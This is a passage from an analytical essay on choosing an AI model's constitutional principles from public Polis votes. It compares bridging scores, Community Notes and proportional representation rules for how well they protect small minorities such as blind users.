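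Smoothing causes most of these failures. Without it, six agreements out of seven would be enough, and only about 4% of such statements would fail. But smoothing also makes a statement that many of the minority reject less likely to pass by luck. If the minority's true support is 60% and the blocs' is still 95%, the statement has about a 3% chance of passing with smoothing and 16% without it. Smoothing therefore suits a convener who worries more about imposing an unwanted principle than about losing a popular one.

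A 1% minority casts one or two votes on an average statement, so smoothing caps its estimated share of agreement at 0.75. Almost no statement could then reach 0.723 unless the blocs were nearly unanimous. Detecting a very small group without collecting more of its votes could therefore ruin the results for everyone.

The remedy is to ask all members of a small group to vote on the statements that are close to the cut-off. With 50 votes from the group instead of seven, those votes would cause a statement with 95% support in every group to fail less than 1% of the time. The convener would have to collect them before the conversation ends, because few participants return. A convener who can't collect more votes could at least publish a range for each score and decide the doubtful cases by hand.

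### Blocking a statement and getting one adopted

Even with perfect estimates, the score does not help a minority's own proposals. Suppose all 50 members of the minority want a principle that only 40% of each of the two blocs supports. If Polis detects the minority as a separate group, the score is 0.4 × 0.4 × 1, or 0.16. If the 50 are instead split between the blocs, their votes raise each bloc's share to 43% and the score to 0.18. Detection slightly lowers the proposal's score because the minority's votes no longer raise the blocs' shares.

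The minority's support cannot raise the score above what the blocs would produce by themselves. Its proposal can pass only if both blocs agree with it at rates of 85% or more, whether two members of the minority support it or all 50 do.

This limit matters because a chatbot still has to respond somehow when no principle applies, and its default may be what the minority objects to. If a model tends to answer with charts, for example, blind users need a principle that calls for descriptions in words. Being able to block principles doesn't help them, because the charts come from the model's default and not from a proposed principle.

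Any small group whose votes are distinctive enough can also block a statement, whatever its reasons. For example, the public constitution tells the model not to encourage racism. If 50 people with distinctive opinions had formed a group and rejected the statements behind that principle, their objection would have counted as much as a disabled minority's objection to an inaccessible design. Fifty people could gain the same power by agreeing in advance to vote in an unusual way. A convener should look beyond the score to who is blocking a statement and what they stand to lose.

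Some minorities are better served by a conversation of their own. CIP describes how the Second Life Project, a community of people returning to society after long prison sentences, used Polis and group-aware consensus to write a constitution for an AI model. They wanted the model always to put legal counsel ahead of contact with parole officers, because therapists employed by parole departments can share what clients tell them. In a national conversation, most people would have had no reason to think of this, and many might have voted "pass" on it.

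However, their constitution governed only their own chatbot. A separate conversation gives a minority no influence over a model that everyone uses. CIP also reports that members of the three communities it worked with often did not use the resulting models much.

### Low polarisation does not rule out a dissenting minority

Huang and colleagues found little polarisation in the 2023 votes and inferred that subgroups were less likely to reject the principles. They calculated the polarisation index for each statement as

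1 − |share agreeing − share disagreeing|

where the vertical bars mean that the sign of the difference doesn't matter. If 5% of participants disagree with a statement and the other 95% agree, the index is 1 − 0.90, or 0.10. A 5% minority could therefore reject a statement unanimously and leave it looking far less divisive than the exercise's median statement, which scored 0.25. The principle in the example with 1,000 people, which 70% of the minority did not support, would have an index of 0.26 if nobody passed, almost exactly the exercise's median.

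The index also can't show whether the same people keep disagreeing. Suppose there are 75 principles, each rejected by 50 of 1,000 participants. The same 50 people could reject all 75, and so oppose the whole constitution. Alternatively, the disagreements could fall at random, so that the average person rejects about four principles and nearly everyone might accept the constitution as a whole. Every principle has an index of 0.10 in both cases.

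The team's second version of the index, which multiplies the original by the share of votes that are not passes, has the same weakness. This adjustment lowered the median to 0.23. The two versions are identical if no one passes.

More elaborate measures of polarisation also tend to give small groups little weight. *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure* (2026) shows that moving a small part of a group to an extreme position does not necessarily increase polarisation, and describes this as consistent with an established view that small groups contribute little to it. This makes such a measure a poor test for a neglected minority, although it is reasonable for measuring whether a society is dividing into hostile camps. *Quantifying and Mitigating Consensus Disparity in Social and Information Networks* (2025) describes a related problem in networks where opinions look moderately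 aligned but one group largely determines the consensus.

Each of the two groups in the 2023 exercise had hundreds of members, so high group-aware consensus scores are better evidence that the groups agreed, but they still show little about the views of 50 people within one group.

The published votes would allow a more direct test. Slightly fewer than half of the 275 statements passed the cut-off, and the average participant probably voted on about 16 of those that passed. If 5% of these votes were disagreements, scattered at random, only about one participant in 1,000 would have rejected five or more statements. If several dozen participants had done so, the convener would have good reason to look for a shared objection, after checking that they weren't answering carelessly. This test requires no opinion map or clustering, and it would work best for detecting a minority that rejects most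 of the constitution, which is the group with the strongest complaint.

### Other bridging rules

Group-aware consensus is one of several methods for bridging, which means ranking statements by their support across groups that usually disagree. The simplest alternative ranks statements only by their lowest level of support in any group. Another uses the geometric mean of the groups' support levels, which is the square root of their product for two groups, the cube root for three, and so on. A third gives larger groups more weight in that mean, in proportion to either their size or its square root.

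The table applies each rule to the principle that 90% of each bloc and 30% of the minority support, and to the minority's own proposal, which all its members and 40% of each bloc support. If the minority is undetected, each bloc contains half of its members.

| Rule | Principle, minority detected | Principle, minority undetected | Minority's own proposal, minority detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product (group-aware consensus) | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
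| Lowest group support | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Geometric mean | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Geometric mean, square-root weights | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| Geometric mean, proportional weights | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.42 |

The rules use different scales. A cut-off of 0.723 for a product of two shares corresponds to 0.85 in the other rows.

The geometric mean removes the penalty for having more groups, since a statement with 88% support in every group scores 0.88 however many groups there are. Within one conversation, it ranks statements in the same order as the product, so it leaves the minority's power unchanged. Weighting groups in proportion to their size takes away nearly all of that power. Weighting them by the square root of their size is a compromise that a convener might reasonably prefer. It gives a group of 50 about a third of the weight of a group of 475, compared with the same weight under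 equal weighting and about a tenth under proportional weighting. None of these rules brings the minority's own proposal close to passing.

Scoring a statement by its lowest level of support in any group gives every group a firmer veto, because enthusiasm in one group can't make up for opposition in another. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) applied this rule to four Polis datasets with two groups each, to test whether ambiguous statements win support from both groups because each can read them in its own way. It found no significant association between ambiguity and this score in any of them. This is some evidence that bridging doesn't mainly reward vagueness, although the public constitution includes a preference for the most "acceptable" response, which shows that vague statements can do well.

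Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, combined the lowest-support rule with groups fixed in advance. Between April and July 2024, they worked with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, grouped as Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. They expected unequal numbers from each side but wanted the sides to have equal influence. The process produced joint statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84% of the participants on every side supported. If the groups' support levels were multiplied instead, a statement with exactly 84% support in all three groups would score only 0.59, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the number of groups.

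Naming the groups in advance removes the need to detect the minorities on the list, but it doesn't help those the organisers didn't think of. Konya and colleagues also point out that with many demographic groups, a good statement can fail because of one low estimate, which may be wrong. Suppose a statement has 90% support in each of 20 groups, and 30 people from each group vote on it. The chance that measured support falls below 80% in at least one group is about 40%.

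The peacebuilders could not vote on every statement, so the software predicted their missing votes from the votes they cast. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) proves that a common method for such predictions can fail completely for a minority whose tastes differ from the majority's. If nobody has asked the minority's members about certain key items, the method may estimate their interest in their own favourites as zero. The formula would then still include a fixed group, but the opinions entered for that group could be wrong.

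To reduce the risk from wrong estimates, Konya and colleagues also ranked the statements with a method from Community Notes, the feature of the social network X in which users write and rate notes that add context to posts. They accepted statements that did well under either method. Community Notes does not sort people into groups at all. Its model predicts each vote as

μ + i_p + i_s + f_p × f_s

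Here μ is the general tendency to agree, and i_p is how much more or less than average this person agrees across all statements. The factors f_p and f_s place the person and the statement on a scale of viewpoints, such as left to right. If both are on the same side, their product is positive and agreement is more likely. The term i_s is the statement's remaining support after allowing for viewpoint. X publishes a note only if its i_s is high enough.

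This approach has two advantages for a process like the 2023 exercise. The result doesn't depend on how many groups the software reports or where it draws the line between them. Participants who agree with everything also distort the result less, because i_p accounts for much of their tendency to agree.

But the method is no better at protecting a small minority whose disagreement lies outside the main dispute. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X uses a single scale of viewpoints to keep the model from fitting noise, and expects to add more scales as the data grow. If the two blocs are at opposite ends of that scale and the minority is spread along it, i_s will mostly reflect the average vote. Counting an agreement as +1 and a disagreement as −1, the minority's 30% support lowers that average only from 0.80 to 0.74, much as an undetected group's would in Polis.

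Misleading votes can make a minority even harder to detect. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) shows mathematically that when Community Notes users don't rate honestly, the model can place part of a minority on the majority's side and so misestimate the minority's share.

### The case for bridging, and which divides should count

In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) observe that many systems reward people for being divisive. Social networks promote what gets a reaction, news organisations need an audience, and politicians learn that inflammatory messages get attention. A system that rewards approval from people who usually disagree would give authors a reason to write something their opponents could accept. Ovadya and Thorburn stress that the aim is to increase understanding and trust across divides so that people can cooperate or argue more productively, rather than to make everybody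 believe the same things.

Agreement across groups is also desirable for AI principles because millions of people with different politics may use the same model. A constitution that 51% of them wrote against the wishes of the other 49% would be hard to defend. A bridging score almost automatically excludes principles that divide people in this way, as it did in 2023 with the opposing statements on the common good and individual liberty.

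Excluding both also left the model without guidance on a question that people care about. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) warn in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* that consensus-seeking methods can flatten conflicting preferences and erase minority voices. They compared several ways of selecting opinions, using data from the Remesh platform, and found that none was best on every democratic criterion. They also note that bridging methods typically do not guarantee that minority opinions will be represented.

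In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) describe bridging as the hypothesis that a statement is representative if people who are otherwise dissimilar endorse it. Others might call a statement representative if most people support it, or if it expresses some group's view well. Revel and Pénigaud think bridging tools can help a public find what it has in common, but caution against using them to make binding decisions. Training a model on statements that score above 0.723 is closer to making a binding decision than to finding common ground.

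Every bridging rule also requires a prior decision about who counts as dissimilar. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) calls identifying people with diverse viewpoints the fundamental challenge of bridging. Polis uses the largest differences in the votes, Community Notes uses one scale of viewpoints, and the organisers of the peacebuilding dialogue used nationality and citizenship. Few would dispute that choice for the dialogue, but it is much less obvious which divides a general-purpose chatbot should bridge. A divide between liberals and conservatives will usually appear in the votes. A divide between people who can see a chart and people who cannot may barely appear, even though it affects what they need from the model far more.

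The size of a disagreement in the votes is a poor measure of whether the people on each side deserve separate consideration. A convener could decide before the vote that certain groups, such as disabled people, will have their own factor in the score, and then add any groups the software finds. The list should be short, since each extra group lowers the scores and adds another noisy estimate. It should also be public, so that people left off it can object.

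*Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, including Audrey Tang, 2025) treats people as members of many overlapping communities, so a blind conservative could count both as blind and as conservative. Polis puts each person in only one group. The paper's proposal for social media also pairs bridging with "balancing". It traces both ideas to a 1947 American commission on press freedom, which wanted newspapers to report as news what a diverse society could agree on (bridging) and to represent divisive opinions fairly (balancing). Group-aware consensus does only the bridging. To balance as well, a convener would have to reserve some of the principles for statements that matter to particular groups but that the rest of the public does not support, which is closer to what proportional voting rules do.

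## Choosing principles by proportional representation

Under proportional representation, a party with 5% of the votes gets about 5% of the seats. A convener could choose principles similarly, treating each statement as a candidate and each agreement as a vote. Group-aware consensus scores statements one at a time and favours those that every opinion group accepts. A proportional rule evaluates the whole set of statements and is designed to include something for any large enough number of people who agree with one another.

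### Justified representation

Suppose n people choose k statements. The chosen set provides justified representation if every group of at least n/k people who all agree with the same statement has at least one member who agrees with a chosen statement.

For example, if twelve people choose four principles for a chatbot, three like-minded people are enough to claim one of the four. Nine people agree that it should be honest, polite and brief, and that it should admit doubt. One of these nine also wants it to rhyme, and another wants it to tell jokes. The remaining three agree with only one statement, that it should describe images in words.

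| Selected principles | Justified representation | Extended version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, polite, brief, admits doubt | No | No | 18.75 |
| Honest, polite, brief, describes images | Yes | Yes | 19.5 |
| Honest, describes images, rhymes, tells jokes | Yes | No | 13 |

Choosing the four most popular statements leaves the three people with nothing. The set with rhymes and jokes includes their principle and passes the test, but it is absurd because three quarters of the voters get little of what they agree on.

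Extended justified representation rules this out. It requires that if a group of at least ℓ × n/k people all agree on at least ℓ statements, at least one of them agrees with at least ℓ of the selected statements. The group of nine is three times n/k and all nine agree on four statements, so at least one of them must agree with at least three of the selected statements.

The scores in the table come from proportional approval voting, a rule that always satisfies the extended version. Each person adds 1 to a set's score for the first selected statement they agree with, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. A fourth principle for the nine would add 9 × 1/4, or 2.25, while a first principle for the other three adds 3. Grossi contrasts this with scoring by coverage, which counts the people who agree with at least one statement in the set. Coverage gives the sensible set and the absurd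 one the same score, since everyone agrees with something in both.

The definition covers every possible group of voters, whether or not anyone has noticed it, so none of this requires clustering. A convener can also check the definition without listing the groups. If n/k people agree with a statement and with nothing in the set, adding that statement would raise the total score by at least n/k. So if no statement outside the set would raise the score that much, no such group exists.

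### Fourteen people and 75 principles

In the 2023 exercise, n/k was 1,002/75, or 13.4, so a group of 14 people who agree with the same statement would have a claim to representation. That is 1.4% of the sample, a far smaller group than Polis could be expected to find.

The claim lapses, though, as soon as one of the 14 agrees with any of the 75 principles. One principle asks for the response with "the most good qualities", so hardly anybody would reject all of them. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, had a similar problem when choosing eight comments from online discussions. Hafid and colleagues report that one or two comments were typically enough to provide justified representation, which left about three quarters of the places unconstrained.

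The extended version does not help much more. A minority of 50 is 3.7 times the minimum size, so it can claim at most three principles, and it has no further claim if one member already agrees with three of the 75. Proportional approval voting gives a similar result. If each minority member agrees with j of the other 74 principles, adding the minority's own statement raises the score by 50/(j + 1). Adding a popular statement whose 850 supporters each agree with about 63 of the 74 raises it by 850/64, or about 13.3. The minority's statement therefore wins the last place only if j is 2 or less.

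A minority that rejects almost the whole constitution would therefore get at least one principle it supports. But if 50 blind participants want images described in words, and also agree with 60 of the principles on honesty and politeness, they would add only 50/61, or 0.8, to their statement's score. A popular statement would score 16 times as high.

A convener who wants proportional rules to help such people has to exclude uncontroversial statements from the proportional count. The convener could fill 50 places with widely supported principles and use a proportional rule to choose the other 25 from the remaining statements. The minimum group size would rise to 41 people (1,002/25), but agreeing that a chatbot should be honest would no longer use up anyone's claim to representation.

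Too few people also voted on each statement. The average statement in 2023 received at most 139 votes, so about two of the 14 people would have voted on their group's statement. If two of 139 voters agree with a statement, its true support could plausibly be from 0.2% to 5%, or between 2 and 51 of the 1,002 participants. The convener therefore could not tell whether the statement had enough supporters to claim a principle.

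### What is possible with incomplete votes

*Representation with Incomplete Votes* works out how many participants a proportional rule needs when nobody votes on every statement. In its model, people arrive at random, and the software can show each of them at most t of the m statements. The software has to choose a representative set of k statements from their answers.

Finding a representative set is nearly impossible if the statements shown to participants are fixed in advance. Suppose there are two places to fill. Half the participants agree only with statement 1, and the other half agree with both statement 2 and statement 3. A representative set must include statement 1, because otherwise half the participants would have no statement they agree with. But all three statements have 50% support, so the software cannot identify statement 1 until it shows some participants two of the three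 together. If the three are among 275 statements, there are 37,675 possible pairs to try.

More participants may be needed when the chosen set of statements is larger. When six statements are to be chosen, seven statements can each have the support of a third of the voters, and every pair can have the joint support of a ninth, so the pattern shows only when participants are asked about three statements at once. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* used a computer search to find cases in which the number of participants needed grows at least as fast as the 11th power of the number of statements. At that rate, doubling the number of statements would multiply the number of participants needed by about 2,000.

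Software that adapts to earlier votes needs far fewer people. It starts with any k statements and shows each newcomer all of them plus a few others. From the answers, it estimates how much each outside statement would raise the proportional approval voting score, and swaps in the best one. It stops when no outside statement would add enough to matter. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, this produces a representative set after at most the following number of participants:

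578 × H × ⌈(m − k)/(t − k)⌉ × [αk² / ((1 − α)k + 1)]³ × ln(4mk⁴/δ)

H is 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k, the half-brackets mean rounding up, and α is the strength of the guarantee. At α = 1, the set fully satisfies extended justified representation, while at α = 0.5 it protects only groups at least twice the normal minimum size. The table applies the formula to 275 statements and 34 votes per person, with a 5% chance of failure.

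| Statements to choose | Participants needed, α = 0.5 | Participants needed, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 million | 3.4 billion |
| 10 | 226 million | 390 billion |
| 75 | Formula does not apply | Formula does not apply |

The formula fails for 75 principles because each participant must vote on the whole current set and at least one more statement, which takes 76 votes. The other figures are large enough to cover any possible pattern of votes. Real opinions are much more regular, so the figures don't show how many people a real conversation needs. They do mean that a convener with 1,000 participants has no mathematical guarantee and must rely on tests.

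### Tests on Polis and Reddit votes

The tests used 13 Polis datasets, each with 87 to 1,000 voters and 31 to 1,719 statements. Each simulated participant voted on 20 statements, and the software chose 5, 7 or 10 statements. It used an improved version of the adaptive method, which keeps earlier votes after a swap and shows promising statements more often.

In 83% of cases, the chosen set reached a score high enough to prove extended justified representation. In every case it reached at least three quarters of that score, which protects any group at least a third larger than the normal minimum size. Choosing the statements with the most agreement fell short in 38% of cases, even with every participant's vote on every statement. A set can fall short and still be representative, because the score is a stricter test than the definition.

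These are good results for 20 votes per person, but the researchers had to predict the missing votes to simulate answers to any question, and predicted opinions may be more regular than real ones. The sets were also small. With ten places, a group needs at least 10% of voters to have a claim to one, so the tests do not show how a minority of 5% would fare.

The researchers also removed every statement that more than 60% of participants approved of, because such statements make the requirement trivial to meet. In the 2023 exercise, a similar filter would have removed nearly every statement that became a principle.

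A test on Reddit data combined votes from two American political forums, one about politics in general and one for conservatives, with 608 voters and 2,135 comments. About 60% of voters approved of seven or more of the ten most popular comments, while about a quarter approved of at most one. Proportional selection with complete votes reduced the share approving of at most one to less than 10%, but it also reduced the share approving of seven or more to about 40%. The adaptive method produced similar shares from 20 votes per person.

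Using it in Polis would mean letting it at least partly control which statements people see, and closing the list of statements early.

### A comparison of selection rules

Hafid and colleagues compared several selection methods, including proportional rules and bridging. They used Remesh dialogues in which Americans answered six questions about the right to protest. Between 105 and 307 people answered each question and voted on some of one another's answers. Remesh's model predicted the missing votes.

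The main measure was the share of people left unrepresented, meaning those who agreed with none of the selected opinions. On two of the six questions, choosing five opinions at random left more than 20% of people unrepresented. On the other four, it left fewer than 5%, so the choice of rule mattered less. The table shows the results for the two harder questions.

| Rule | What it selects | People left unrepresented |
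|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Opinions with the most agreement | As many as random choice, or more |
| Bridging | Opinions with the highest minimum support across five political leanings | Fewer than popularity, usually more than the proportional rules |
| Diversity | Opinions that leave no other opinion far from a selected one | Sometimes fewer than the proportional rules in medium-sized sets |
| Justified representation | Opinions with the most support among people who have nothing yet | Far fewer than popularity, especially in small sets |
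| Balanced version | As above, but each opinion can stand for only an equal share of people | Similar to justified representation |
| Balanced and diverse version | As above, but avoiding near-duplicates | Typically the fewest in sets of two or three |

Selecting by popularity can do worse than chance because it tends to pick several versions of one opinion, all with the same supporters. The proportional rules avoided this, and their sets still usually contained an opinion about as acceptable across the political spectrum as any that popularity selected. Bridging did better on this measure, which it is designed to maximise.

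The comparison supports proportional rules for short lists but provides less evidence about long ones. The predicted votes are a weakness, so Hafid and colleagues repeated the analysis with real votes from a British study, in which people in 174 groups of five voted on one another's opinions. The proportional rules again left fewer people unrepresented when the set contained more than one opinion. But a group of five is a poor test of what happens to 5% of a large population, and the British data could not be used to test bridging because they did not include political leanings.

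With 75 principles as popular as those of 2023, almost everybody agrees with at least one. Almost everybody would then count as represented on this measure under all the rules, including people whose one important request had failed.

### Whether people feel represented

All these tests define representation by a formula. For an MIT master's thesis, *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, Venkat (2024) instead asked people how well a summary represented their concerns. The randomised trial used a nationally representative sample and compared three methods of reducing an online discussion to a few comments. The first was Polis's own, which is based on opinion groups. The second was inspired by computational social choice, the field that developed justified representation, and aimed to include all perspectives. The third was based on formal argumentation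 and tried to ensure that the comments presented as one perspective didn't contradict each other.

The social-choice summary consistently did better than Polis's. This is probably the most direct evidence against relying on opinion groups, because the comparison used random assignment and the same outcome for both methods. Venkat cautions that the social-choice method needs more theoretical work before it fully suits real conversations.

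The result also concerns summaries, which policymakers read before making decisions. People may be glad to see their concern in a summary without wanting every comment in it to become a rule. An advantage measured across the whole sample could come mostly from large groups, since a 5% minority contributes only 5% of the answers.

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) studied opinions about how chatbots should adapt to their users. They used a language model to produce a short list of statements that would represent people proportionally, then matched 100 new participants to the statements, 20 to each. Of the participants, 54 said their statement captured their view "exceptionally" and 30 said it did so "excellently". The figures for a simpler baseline list were similar, at 50 and 28, so most of the success may be due to having several well-written statements to match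 people with.

### Blocking power in proportion to size

Proportional rules can also limit which statements minorities can block. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the proportional veto core, an idea from the early 1980s. A group with 30% of the voters can block a statement if there is a set of more than 70% of the alternatives that every member prefers to it. In general, for a group with a share s of the voters, the set must contain more than a share 1 − s of the alternatives. The core consists of the statements that no group can block.

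With 1,002 voters and 275 statements, a group of 50 could block a statement only if all its members preferred the same 262 statements to it. A group of 14 would need to agree on 272, so it could block only a statement that all its members ranked in their bottom three. Unlike group-aware consensus, the veto core gives every group a little blocking power, which grows with the group's size, and the software doesn't have to identify the group first.

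Chooi and colleagues were mainly interested in statements written by a language model. Because a model can write any number of statements, the size of a set of alternatives is the probability that the model would write one of them. If it writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and an insult to some minority 1% of the time, a minority of 2% can block the insult, because its members prefer 99% of the alternatives. The choice of model therefore matters, since the same 2% could not block the insult if the model wrote it half the time.

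To find a statement in the core, the software collects many statements, picks a voter at random and removes the statement that voter likes least. It repeats this with new random voters until one statement is left. The result is only approximately in the core, with a margin of error ε. A group then needs a set larger than 1 − s + ε to block a statement, so a group whose share is ε or less cannot block anything. The table gives the sample sizes for a 95% chance of success.

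| Margin ε | Groups with some blocking power | Statements needed to include an acceptable one | Statements and answers needed to identify one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Above 20% | 15 | 2,400 |
| 0.1 | Above 10% | 30 | 10,800 |
| 0.05 | Above 5% | 60 | 48,000 |
| 0.025 | Above 2.5% | 120 | 211,000 |

The figures in the last column do not depend on population size, so a country needs no larger a sample than a city. But they roughly quadruple whenever ε is halved, and Chooi and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in the worst case. Giving a 5% minority even half its normal power would take about 211,000 statements and almost as many answers.

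No voter could pick the worst of 211,000 statements, and finding it by comparing two at a time would take each voter nearly as many comparisons as there are statements left. In simulations with preferences generated by ChatGPT, much smaller samples worked well, while common voting rules sometimes chose statements far outside the core. However, simulated people may disagree in more orderly ways than real people do.

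A fixed list of 275 statements makes the task easier because nobody has to sample them. A convener could ask 200 randomly chosen participants, one after another, to delete the statement they like least, which would leave 75. A 5% minority would make about ten of the deletions. The published guarantee covers only a procedure that continues until one statement is left, so this version would need its own analysis. Participants would also have to read up to 275 statements, whereas participants in 2023 voted on about 34.

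### A principle binds everyone

The most serious objection to proportional rules is that a principle in an AI model's constitution is more like a law than a seat in parliament. A small party with a seat can speak and vote, but it needs a majority to pass a law. A principle takes effect without a further vote and affects everyone who uses the model, including millions who never took part. A principle that 14 participants want and the other 988 oppose should not be included.

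In the 2023 exercise, few participants wanted the AI to be a minister of religion, but under a proportional rule, 14 supporters who agreed with no other statement would have had a claim to its inclusion. The rule might well also select both opposing statements on the common good and individual liberty, since each had many supporters. Members of a parliament can argue about opposing views, but a grader model that applied both statements would push the model in training one way and then the other.

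The objection seems right when other people are opposed, but much weaker when they don't care. Proportional rules count only agreements, so they treat 900 people who pass on a statement about image descriptions the same as 900 people who reject a robot priest. Polis records passes and disagreements separately, so a convener could reserve some places for statements that a minority supports and that, say, fewer than 10% of voters disagree with. This would admit the statement about image descriptions and exclude the one about the priest, but it would also let any 10% of voters keep a minority's statement out of those places.

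Another reply is to use proportional rules only to choose what people discuss. Revel, Milli and colleagues had this use in mind, since their method selects comments for a platform to highlight. A convener could pick 25 statements this way and show all of them to all 1,002 participants, which takes fewer votes than people cast in 2023. A 5% minority would then cast about 50 votes on each statement instead of seven, and everyone would have considered its proposal before the final choice. This concedes the main point of the objection, because the majority can still reject the proposal.

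Limited vetoes go further, because the majority can't overrule them. They help a minority that a proposed principle would harm, such as people at risk from an abusive partner, but they can't add a principle that a minority needs. Their drawback is that a small group will sometimes remove a principle nearly everyone wants. Fifty people acting together could delete the most popular principles in the list, though only about ten of them.

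The remaining possibility is to let the model behave differently for different users. Someone who uses a screen reader could get descriptions in words, a religious user could turn off role-play involving God, and anyone could stop the model from storing conversations. No majority has to give anything up, so the conflict over a single list mostly disappears, but only for behaviour that affects nobody except the user. A setting cannot resolve a dispute over whether the model should help write insulting messages about other people, because the targets don't control the setting. Users also have to know that a setting exists and be able to change it safely, which someone with a controlling partner may not be able to do. Some common rules must also remain, because somebody has to decide which behaviour users can change, and that decision binds everyone.
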